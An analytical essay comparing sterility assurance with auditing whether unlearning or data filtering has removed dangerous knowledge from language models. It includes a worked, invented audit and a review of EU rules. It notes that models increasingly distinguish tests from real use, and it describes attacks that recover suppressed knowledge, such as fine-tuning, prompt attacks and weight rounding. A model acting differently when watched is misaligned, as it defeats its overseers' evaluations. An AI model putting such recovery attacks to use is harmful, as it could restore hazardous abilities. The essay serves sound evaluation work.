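Some people argue that decisions require a stated posterior (the probability after seeing the evidence). A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to weigh the probability that the model still has the knowledge, and a limit on the success rate of one kind of attempt does not give that probability. Kaur's proposed reporting form for clean results therefore includes the prior odds and the loss ratio as well as the sample size. Veterinary authorities have worked this way for years, using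 numbers based partly on expert opinion.

The objection is that the two most important inputs are close to arbitrary. With r = 0.7 and five failures, a blind-spot probability of 1% gives a 2.3% chance that the model retains the knowledge, 10% gives 19% and 30% gives 41%. The failures give no basis for choosing between these values, and a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to pick the lowest. Butler and Finelli made a similar complaint about software, where engineers assumed that failures were independent, which no feasible test could confirm. A posterior given to two significant figures also looks like a measurement, and people will quote it without the assumptions. The zero-failure bound needs no prior, so its 95% guarantee holds whatever the auditor believes.

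Defenders reply that a bare bound relies on the same judgements without stating them. "Fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed" covers only attempts like the tested ones, and a reader who takes it as grounds for release has assumed, without giving a number, that every other route is negligible. This seems right about how people use bounds, though it doesn't make a particular figure of 10% better founded. Wahlström and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness better by publishing their result under several assumptions, which let readers see that the prior barely mattered by 2009 while the design prevalence mattered a great deal.

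A failed attempt can be useful even if no one assigns it a probability. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that the probabilistic account fits badly with sciences of the deep past, where researchers seldom expect to find evidence even for true hypotheses. Brewer holds that missing evidence is useful there because it gives researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions. Similarly, an auditor can treat a weak attack's failure as a reason to find out whether the attack could have reached the knowledge at all, without claiming that the failure raises the probability that the knowledge was removed.

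The formula can also be solved for the blind-spot probability, which avoids having to defend a value for it. To put the chance of retention below 1% after many failed attacks of one kind, a person must believe that the probability of a shared blind spot is below 0.43% if r is 0.7, and below about 1% even if r is 0.5.

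## Sterility assurance as a model for claims that cannot be tested directly

Manufacturers of syringes, implants and injectable drugs claim a level of safety that they could not show by testing the finished product. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* (Lambert, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) quotes the European standard EN 556-1, under which a company may label a device sterilized in its sealed package as sterile only if the "theoretical probability" of a living microbe on it is at most one in a million. Microbiologists call this probability the sterility assurance level, or SAL.

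A common sterility test takes 20 items from a batch and checks them for microbial growth. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, all 20 are clean 82% of the time. If only 0.1% is contaminated, the batch passes 98% of the time, according to the US drug regulator's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004). By the zero-failure bound, showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million clean items, and the tester has to open each one. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the sterilisation of the medicinal product, active substance, excipient* (2019) therefore states that sterility "cannot be assured by testing". European Union rules of 2025 on veterinary medicines also forbid manufacturers to rely on end-of-line tests alone. Manufacturers instead base their claims of sterility on evidence about the production process.

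### Twelve tenfold reductions

Steam kills bacterial spores, a dormant and very tough form of some bacteria, in a roughly constant proportion each minute. The D-value is the time that kills 90% of them at a given temperature. If an item starts with N₀ spores, then after t minutes

expected survivors = N₀ · 10^(−t/D)

This law holds if every spore has the same chance of dying in each minute, regardless of what happens to the others. The table uses a D-value of 1.5 minutes at 121 °C, the lowest that the European Medicines Agency accepts for test spores without extra data.

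| Minutes at 121 °C | Expected survivors per item | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | colonies to count |
| 9 | 1 | growth in about 63% of items |
| 12 | 0.01 | growth in one item in 100 |
| 18 | 0.000001 | no growth in any affordable sample |

Six tenfold reductions bring a million spores down to one expected survivor, and six more bring the expected number down to one millionth. When the expected number is far below one, it approximately equals the probability that any spore survives, so after 18 minutes about one item in a million still has a live spore.

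Real products usually start with far fewer microbes. Under the agency's limits, a 100-millilitre bottle may hold about 100 before steam treatment. The standard European cycle of 15 minutes at 121 °C gives ten tenfold reductions, which would leave 10^−8 expected survivors even if all 100 were as heat-resistant as the test spores.

Companies check the process with biological indicators, carriers that hold a known number of resistant spores, typically a million. In the half-cycle method, a form of overkill sterilization, a company finds an exposure that kills the spores on every indicator, then doubles it for production.

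This takes very few indicators. If each has λ expected survivors, the probability that n indicators all have no survivors is e^(−nλ). Three indicators with no survivors therefore exclude a λ above about 1 at 95% confidence, so the half cycle achieved at least six reductions. If the law holds, the full cycle achieves twelve, which would take 3 million items to show directly.

A developer could apply this method by unlearning until every recovery attempt failed and then training for the same number of steps again. The extra steps would help only if each one destroyed a fixed share of the remaining knowledge. RMU probably doesn't work that way, because further training changes very little once the activations are close to their target.

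### The toughest spore in the coldest corner

A sterilizer doesn't heat its load evenly. Lambert and colleagues explain that companies must show that the process kills enough of the most resistant microbes, even in the hardest places to reach in the load and inside the product. If a company uses indicators, their spores must be harder to kill than the microbes the product naturally carries. A cycle that kills the spores in the coldest part of the load should then kill all the other microbes too.

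Unlearning has no such worst case, because nobody has established which kind of knowledge is hardest to remove. Planted facts are a poor candidate, because unlearning seems to remove fresh facts more easily than old ones. A biological indicator that died before the microbes it stands for would be useless. Facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's original training data might serve better. Which knowledge is hardest to remove could also depend on the unlearning method, just as the most resistant microbe depends on the kind of sterilization, so testers choose the organism to match.

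Even for sterility, the worst case covers only a stated list of hazards. The European Medicines Agency's sterilisation guideline covers bacteria, fungi and bacterial toxins but not viruses or prions, the misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as scrapie.

The FDA also requires companies to check that the test could detect a microbe. Before relying on a growth medium, a laboratory adds fewer than 100 microbes to it and confirms that they grow. If the product slows growth, the laboratory has to dilute it, wash it out or neutralize it. Without this step, a product that inhibits microbes without killing them could pass as sterile. An unlearned model that learns everything slowly could pass a relearning attack in the same way.

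### Survivor curves that flatten

Some researchers in the field criticize the extrapolation to one in a million. In *The limits of sterility assurance*, von Woedtke and Kramer accept that heat may give a straight line when the logarithm of the survivors is plotted against time. They tested other methods on spores, from a million per item down to about 0.01, and never got a straight line. Many of the curves fell steeply and then flattened. In earlier work they cite, a radiation dose of 1 kilogray (kGy) killed 99.9% of the microbes, but the rest needed at least five times as much. The usual explanation is that a small part of the population is more resistant. Experiments can measure down to only about 0.01 survivors per item, so nobody has observed the four further tenfold reductions needed to reach one in a million.

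Suppose that 99.9% of a million spores have a D-value of 1 minute and the other thousand have one of 5 minutes. A tester who counts survivors every minute for six minutes and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts gets an R² of 0.95. *Using nitric oxide (NO) for gas sterilization at room temperature* follows an international standard in requiring only 0.8. The fitted line puts the SAL at 10^−6 after about 17 minutes, but an average of 0.45 resistant spores per item would still be alive then, and reaching 10^−6 takes 45 minutes. The half-cycle method does better, because three indicators are unlikely to all be sterile before 15 minutes, but the full cycle of 30 minutes still leaves about one item in a thousand contaminated.

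Survival curves under heat may not be straight lines either. *Quantitative and Fast Sterility Assurance Testing of Surfaces* describes spores under dry heat at 105 °C. Counting colonies gave a curve that flattened, with a D-value of 3.4 minutes. Counting spores that could still begin to germinate gave an 18-minute delay before the count fell, a tail afterward, and a D-value of 25.6 minutes. The second D-value is doubtful, because the surface tested sterile after an hour, while seven tenfold reductions at that rate would take three hours. The D-value depends on what counts as alive, much as a recovery rate depends on what counts as knowledge. *Ultraviolet (UV-C) inactivation of Enterococcus faecium, Salmonella choleraesuis and Salmonella typhimurium* lists eight possible shapes for survival curves and notes that the straight-line model fails for most of them.

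The radiation standard, ISO 11137, already accounts for resistant microbes by assuming a mixture of resistances, so each further tenfold reduction in survivors requires a larger increase in dose than the one before. The table gives the standard's doses for an item that carries seven microbes on average, as a membrane for gum surgery did in *Determination of the Sterilization Dose of Gamma-Ray Irradiation*.

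| Sterility assurance level | Dose (kGy) | Extra dose for this reduction (kGy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 4.8 | |
| 10^−3 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 10^−4 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 10^−5 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| 10^−6 | 17.1 | 3.4 |

A company can irradiate 100 items at 4.8 kGy, which should leave about one contaminated. If the result is consistent with that, the company uses 17.1 kGy in production. This still extrapolates over four tenfold reductions in the chance of contamination, but along a curve rather than a straight line.

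Defenders such as Lambert and colleagues, who work in the device industry, also cite decades of US data with no hospital infections linked to products that were sterilized in their final package. Von Woedtke and Kramer answer that infection rates could hardly reveal a difference between a sterility assurance level (SAL) of 10^−6 and one of 10^−3. The data therefore support the sterilization practice more than the 10^−6 figure. For heat-sensitive reusable devices, von Woedtke and Kramer propose claiming an SAL of 10^−3, which is one tenfold step beyond what experiments can measure. An auditor who extrapolates from her own attacks on a language model would do well to stay similarly close to what she has measured.

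### Looking for a D-value of knowledge

To extrapolate as sterilizer engineers do, a developer would need experiments that increase the strength of removal step by step and measure how much knowledge remains. Most experiments published so far vary something other than the strength of removal.

Rathi and Radford varied the size of the model, and the loss on medical text fell more slowly with size for filtered models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) turns such curves into a common unit for three removal methods. Its researchers trained four unfiltered models, with 34 to 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and fitted

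loss = α · C^(−β)

where C is the computation used for training, and α and β are constants. With this curve they converted each treated model's loss on biology into an equivalent amount of unfiltered training, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. The raw loss is a poor guide, because lowering it from 10 to 9 takes much less training than lowering it from 3 to 2.

If filtered models follow the same kind of curve with a smaller exponent β′, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β′/β). If β′ is half of β, a hundred times as much training makes the slowdown ten times as large. A researcher could test this law by using small models to predict the slowdown of a large one. But the law describes the effect of more training, whereas a D-value describes the effect of more removal. A slowdown of 30 also doesn't mean that a thirtieth of the facts remain.

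O'Brien and colleagues tested a strict filter and a milder one in which a trained classifier reviewed the documents that the key terms had flagged. The strict filter gave the lowest WMDP scores and lowered general knowledge by less than one percentage point. They also tried combinations of filters at two stages of training. These tests are useful for choosing a filter, but they cover too few strengths to show how the effect changes with strength. The noise settings in the UNDO experiments and the eight saved versions of each method in Che and colleagues' tampering study come closer to a series of doses, though neither gives a rule for predicting the effect of doses beyond those tried.

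Resistance to relearning is also a doubtful measure of what knowledge remains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained without any of the harmful documents has no information about that particular sample, but that this places no limit on how easily it will learn such material later. Harmless documents can still support the harmful task. The paper also describes a one-pass change to some of the weights in a model's attention layers that needs no training and leaves the model's outputs unchanged. After this change, one of O'Brien and colleagues' models became slower to recover than a more strictly filtered one, although the change had removed nothing from it. Resistance to relearning can therefore rise without any removal, just as a product that inhibits microbial growth can look sterile when it is not.

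*DETER* (2026) explicitly aims for resistance to relearning. It uses the unwanted documents during the original training to suppress the subject repeatedly, then compares how much fine-tuning it takes to relearn the subject with the amount needed for filtered models and for RMU. This comparison can show which method makes relearning harder, but not how much knowledge remains.

A proper dose-response experiment could remove 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the documents on a harmless subject, train a model on each remainder, and predict the result for 99.99% before training that model. The curve would probably not be straight. If a thousand documents repeat the same fact and a model needs only ten to learn it, removing the first 99% may change little. At the highest removal levels, the model may still work out some answers from related documents, however many direct ones are gone. Such a curve would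 have a delay and a tail, like the one for dry-heat spores, and a straight line through its steep middle would underestimate the knowledge remaining at high doses.

### Keeping microbes out

Heat or radiation would ruin some drugs, so their manufacturers sterilize the liquid and the containers separately and combine them in very clean rooms, a method called aseptic processing. This method has no final killing step, so no D-value can support a claim about the finished product. Instead, the manufacturer runs its filling line with a growth medium in place of the drug and waits at least 14 days to see whether anything grows.

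The FDA suggests 5,000 to 10,000 containers as a starting point for each run, at least three successful runs for a new line, and new runs every six months. A run should include the conditions most likely to cause contamination, such as tired operators and shift changes. In a run of fewer than 5,000, one contaminated container is reason to revalidate the line. Three clean runs of 10,000 give a 95% upper limit of one contaminated container in 10,000, which is a hundred times the SAL for a terminally sterilized device. Regulators prefer a final sterilization step when the product can withstand it. According to the FDA, nearly all drugs recalled between 1980 and 2000 for nonsterility or lack of sterility assurance were made by aseptic processing.

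Filtering training data resembles aseptic processing, because it keeps the unwanted material out, while unlearning resembles sterilizing the finished product. Regulators prefer sterilizing the finished product, which would favour unlearning, but the evidence on models so far favours filtering. Heat sterilization is accepted because it follows a well-studied law for how microbes die, and unlearning has no comparable law.

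A developer can still copy the growth-medium run by sending a harmless subject through the whole filtering and training process and then trying to recover knowledge of it from the model. Rathi and Radford's use of medicine comes close to this. The developer can also test the filter directly, as drug companies do. The FDA expects a filter that sterilizes liquids to hold back at least 10 million bacteria per square centimetre of filter surface, usually of a species chosen for its small size. The equivalent for a data filter would be to plant thousands of documents on the subject that avoid its usual vocabulary. If the filter catches all of 3,000 planted documents, the developer can be 95% confident that it would miss at most 0.1% of similar ones.

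Drug companies can also combine the two approaches. Lambert and colleagues describe an example from the technical specification ISO/TS 19930, in which an aseptic line contaminates one container in 10,000 and the containers then receive a mild heat treatment. The calculation assumes that the remaining microbes are no more heat-resistant than the standard test spores, which the company can check by growing the contaminants from its trial runs and heating them. A developer who filters training data and then applies unlearning would need a similar check. If she used the same list of key terms for both, the unlearning would probably miss the same documents that the filter missed.

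### Release without a test

Some manufacturers release sterilized products without testing any items from the batch for sterility. This practice, called parametric release, relies instead on records of time, temperature and other sterilization conditions. *Guidance on Parametric Release*, from PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, describes the other controls required, including limits on contamination before sterilization, a barrier against mixing treated and untreated goods, planned maintenance, staff training and control of any change to the process.

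Much of this could carry over to a developer who filters training data. She could record which documents went into training and which version of the filter screened them, and reassess the claim after any further training. That would guard against ordinary mistakes, such as releasing the wrong model. But a drug company can rely on its temperature record because experiments have linked those temperatures to the number of spores killed. Without earlier experiments linking the two, a developer cannot use a record that the filter ran correctly to infer how much the model learned from the rest of the data.

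### A hazard that does not look for gaps

A company that has tested the coldest spot in its sterilizer has covered the worst conditions that microbes could meet by chance, but an attacker deliberately searches for a language model's weakest point. Companies also monitor the number and resistance of the microbes on their products to make sure that neither rises, whereas the number and strength of attacks on a model will almost certainly rise because new ones keep appearing after its release.

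The SAL also applies to separate items, so if one syringe in a million carries a live spore, only one patient in a million is exposed. Downloaded copies of an unlearned model are identical, so if the knowledge survives in one, it survives in all of them, and a single person who finds a way to recover it can publish the method. A figure of one in a million for such a model could only describe how often the developer's process leaves knowledge behind across many different models, and no developer has made enough models to measure that rate.

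## What an audit report can state when every attempt has failed

An auditor whose recovery attempts have all failed can choose among several statements to sign. The table orders them from weakest to strongest.

| Statement | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These attempts failed | A definition of recovery fixed in advance and a record of every attempt | A success missing from the record, or one the scoring overlooked |
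| Attempts drawn this way succeed at most this often | A described attack distribution and a random sample from it | A larger sample from the same distribution with a higher success rate |
| Recovery costs at least this much by the tested routes | Relearning runs long enough to teach a reference model, with search costs counted | A cheaper recovery by one of those routes |
| Retention is improbable to a stated degree | A prior, detection power measured on positive controls, and an allowance for shared blind spots | A series of audits in which models rated 5% likely to retain the knowledge do so far more often |
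| The knowledge is absent | Evidence from outside the tests, such as a training record | One genuine recovery, by any route |

A new attack can refute the strongest statement, that the model lacks the knowledge, and leave weaker ones true. Suppose an auditor finds that at most 1% of prompts from some distribution elicit the knowledge, and a month later someone recovers it by rounding the model's weights. The auditor's bound is still correct, but a reader who took it to mean that the model lacked the knowledge was misled.

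The statement that a model is unlikely to retain the knowledge is the hardest to check. If an auditor puts the chance of retention at 5% and someone then recovers the knowledge, that does not show her estimate was wrong, because she would expect retention in about one of every twenty such cases. Only a long record of audits could show whether her percentages are right, and nobody has such a record for unlearning.

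The weaker statements are enough for some purposes. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a model that doesn't produce certain content may be enough for a developer who only wants to keep users from seeing it, but argues that this is output control and should not be called unlearning. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers match their claims to the demonstrated results and report costs, limits of control and formal guarantees separately.

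### How published claims compare with their evidence

Li and colleagues tested RMU with linear probes and two GCG prompts. Their results support the claim that these attacks did not recover the knowledge, but not their conclusion that such attacks cannot recover it.

O'Brien and colleagues' claim about their filtered models stays closer to the evidence. They specify the recovery method and the budget, up to 10,000 steps of training, so a reader knows what would count as a counterexample. The claim's main weakness is that it rests on only four runs.

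OpenAI's researchers claimed that even their most dangerous version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on average, but one stronger attack could overturn that claim.

Other developers have declined to claim inability at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes companies that added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as an equivalence test does. They could have described the same results as "We found no evidence of help", but that would put the burden on the claim that the models help.

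### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has applied unlearning to a model with 7 billion parameters, targeting a dangerous branch of virology, and wants to publish the weights. The figures in this example are invented, except for the training cost of about $100 for 10,000 steps, which is based on the attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

The auditor writes 1,000 cloze questions with four answer choices each. Her reference is a public model of similar size whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data. An attempt counts as a recovery if the attacked model scores at least five percentage points above the reference model after the same attack. Someone who knew about 67 answers and guessed the rest would score about five points higher than someone who guessed them all. If both models answered at random, the attacked model would still score at least five points higher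 about once in 200 comparisons, so she also requires the gap to appear on a second, sealed set of questions that covers the same facts in different words.

She chooses four attack routes and draws the settings at random from ranges she wrote down beforehand. A prompt technique counts as one attempt, even though she applies it to all 1,000 questions. All 120 attempts fail.

| Route | Attempts on the audited model | 95% limit on success rate | Positive controls recovered |
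|---|---|---|---|
| Training on texts about the subject | 30 runs of 10,000 steps | 9.5% | 33 of 36 |
| Training on other texts | 30 runs of 1,000 steps | 9.5% | 28 of 36 |
| Prompts | 40 techniques | 7.2% | 15 of 36 |
| Rounding weights or disturbing activations | 20 settings | 13.9% | 20 of 36 |

The last column comes from 36 models that a separate team built for her. Each model contains 150 of the 1,000 answers. The team hid this knowledge in six ways, using each method on six models. She runs the same attacks on all 36 and on 20 models that never had the knowledge, and gets no false alarms on those 20.

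In 34 of the 36 controls, at least one of the four routes recovers the knowledge. If the routes missed controls independently, all four would miss the same one with probability 3/36 × 8/36 × 21/36 × 16/36, or 0.5%, which gives an expected 0.2 such controls out of 36. There are two, and their knowledge was hidden by the same method, so the four routes are all weak against that method.

The full set of attacks costs about $4,000 per model, or about $232,000 for the audited model, the reference and the 56 controls. An audit without controls would cost far less, but its 120 failures would be almost impossible to interpret.

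In the relearning runs, the reference model's fastest run reached a score of 50% after 6,000 steps, and the audited model's reached it after 5,400, or 0.9 times as many. The audited model's figure comes from the fastest of 30 runs, so at 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of runs with settings drawn the same way would be faster. Those 5,400 steps cost about $55, or about $3,000 if the attacker has to pay for all 30 runs to find the best settings. The audited model therefore resists relearning nearly as much as a model without the knowledge would, but an attacker who already has suitable texts could overcome that resistance for very little money.

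She uses the 87.5% from the tampering record as the prior probability that the model retains the knowledge. All four routes missed retained knowledge in 2 of 36 cases, so she puts the chance of such a miss at 5.6%. The formula for failed attacks then gives a 28% probability of retention. The table shows how this probability changes with other inputs.

| Basis for the chance that all four routes miss | Chance of a miss | Retention, prior of 50% | Retention, prior of 87.5% |
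|---|---|---|---|
| Routes treated as independent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 of 36 controls missed | 5.6% | 5.3% | 28% |
| 95% upper limit for 2 of 36 | 16.5% | 14% | 54% |
| 2 of the 6 controls that hid knowledge in the same way | 33% | 25% | 70% |

The false-alarm rate matters less. The 20 clean results are consistent with up to 13.9% of models without the knowledge setting off an alarm, and at that rate the 28% rises only to 31%.

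### The statement she can sign

Her report could read as follows.

> We attacked the model 120 times by four routes, with settings drawn at random from ranges we had fixed beforehand. No attempt raised its score five points or more above that of a model that never had the knowledge and underwent the same attack. At 95% confidence, fewer than 9.5% of training runs of the kinds we sampled would succeed, fewer than 7.2% of prompt techniques, and fewer than 13.9% of settings for rounding or disturbing the model. In our fastest run, the model relearned the subject to a score of 50% in 5,400 steps, which cost about $55 in computing at 2026 prices. A model that never had the knowledge needed 6,000 steps. The same attacks found the knowledge in 34 of 36 models built to hide 150 of the 1,000 tested answers, and flagged none of the 20 models without it. Based on earlier methods, we started from an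 87.5% chance that the model had kept at least 150 of the answers, and we now put it at 28%. The figure would be 3% if our four routes failed independently, and 70% if this model hides knowledge the way the two models we missed did. We did not test other routes or runs longer than 10,000 steps, and we do not claim that the knowledge is absent.

The most doubtful number is the 5.6% chance that all four routes miss retained knowledge. The prior is also rough, but lowering it from 87.5% to 50% reduces the final probability of retained knowledge from 28% to 5%, while plausible miss rates give anything from 3% to 70%. The controls also cover only the ways of hiding knowledge that the other team thought of. If unlearning hid the knowledge in some other way, the 36 controls give no information about the miss rate.

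The auditor cannot honestly sign a statement that retention is improbable. To bring the probability of retention below 5% from the same prior, she would have to show that the four routes miss retained knowledge less than 0.75% of the time. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 400 controls without a miss, and the attacks alone would cost $1.6 million. A developer who had filtered the training data and could defend a prior of 12.5% would get a probability of 0.8% from the same 120 failures and two misses. Reducing the prior by changing how the developer builds the model can therefore be much cheaper than reducing the probability by testing.

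### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive evidence. Its chapter on safety and security covers any claim that a model's risks are acceptable, including a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. The table compares the invented audit with the chapter's measures on accepting risk, reporting and evaluation.

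| Part of the audit | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Definition of recovery | Describing how they scored each evaluation; no duty to fix the scoring in advance |
| Strength of attacks | Matching the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, and testing safeguards under attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking |
| Budget | Adequate computation, staff and time; 20 business days is the example of a suitable period |
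| Positive controls | No duty to use them |
| Confidence level | None; a risk estimate may be a word such as "moderate" |
| Blind spots | A safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments |
| Refutation | Listing the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold |

The Code's strongest requirements concern the effort behind each attack. A provider that only asked an unlearned model a few hundred plain questions would not meet them if the relevant attackers could fine-tune the model. Evaluators must also have suitable access, which may include the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the provider itself describes the attackers whose abilities the evaluators must match, and the Code does not specify how many attempts are enough.

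The chapter mentions "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a certain trait, among possible evaluation methods. Positive controls could count as model organisms, but a provider can satisfy the measure with other methods and never learn how often its attacks fail to recover knowledge that a model has. The invented auditor could write "unlikely" instead of 28%, and the format would be acceptable.

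Taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been is close to using the base rate of broken claims as a prior. The provider chooses the size of the safety margin but must justify it in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Providers must also submit at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples help outsiders interpret the results, but five samples without a success rule out only success rates above 45%.

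The Code also reduces some duties, including by waiving independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks a provider has already found acceptable. Among other conditions, the model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. An unlearned model that merely suppresses knowledge could easily meet this condition. There must also be no known differences between the models, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. That should stop a provider from claiming the reduced duties if it knows its unlearning method breaks easily, but it helps less when nobody has yet attacked the method.

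### Guidance from evaluators and scientists

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing a model at the upper limit of its abilities to reduce the risk of underestimating it. Testers should use whatever improves its performance, from careful prompts to outside tools. In the tampering study, the institute's own secret prompt attack sometimes did better than fine-tuning, so an audit that relied on fine-tuning alone could have underestimated a model.

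METR (2024) gives guidance on evaluating AI systems that act on their own. Its example protocol tried to avoid excessive caution, and METR advised separate evaluations for risks the protocol didn't cover. The elicitation guidelines recommend checks on whether an evaluation is valid. The *autonomy evals guide* describes METR's level of effort as a reasonable balance between safety and cost, and lists a shortage of difficult tasks among its weaknesses.

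METR also published a short report on research that could set the size of a "safety margin" for what improvements after testing might add to a model. The margin is necessary because, as *The Elicitation Game* notes, people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. Tampering raised the scores of unlearned Llama 3 models by up to 47 points, so an auditor who has tried only plain questions would need a very wide margin if the weights will be public.

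The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it sets no standard for controls, budgets or confidence levels. But its findings affect how reliable any claim of inability is. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will not behave harmfully. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An auditor who builds her controls from models that behave the same way in tests and real use will overestimate her power to detect knowledge in models that don't.

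### What outsiders can check

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about external evaluations of models. The Office can also evaluate models itself, and it can compare what providers disclose with the rules on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) made this kind of comparison for eight companies, noting for example whether they reported results with more computation or several tries per question.

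In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers don't have to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her objection applies to audits in which every attempt failed, because a developer may have restarted the count after each success.

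Independent auditors would make such omissions harder. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial, managerial and operational independence from providers. In November, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals on evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Its questions include whether these evaluators may publish what access the company refused, and whether a report should indicate what the company redacted and whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A single redacted recovery would change the conclusion of a report that rests on zero successes.
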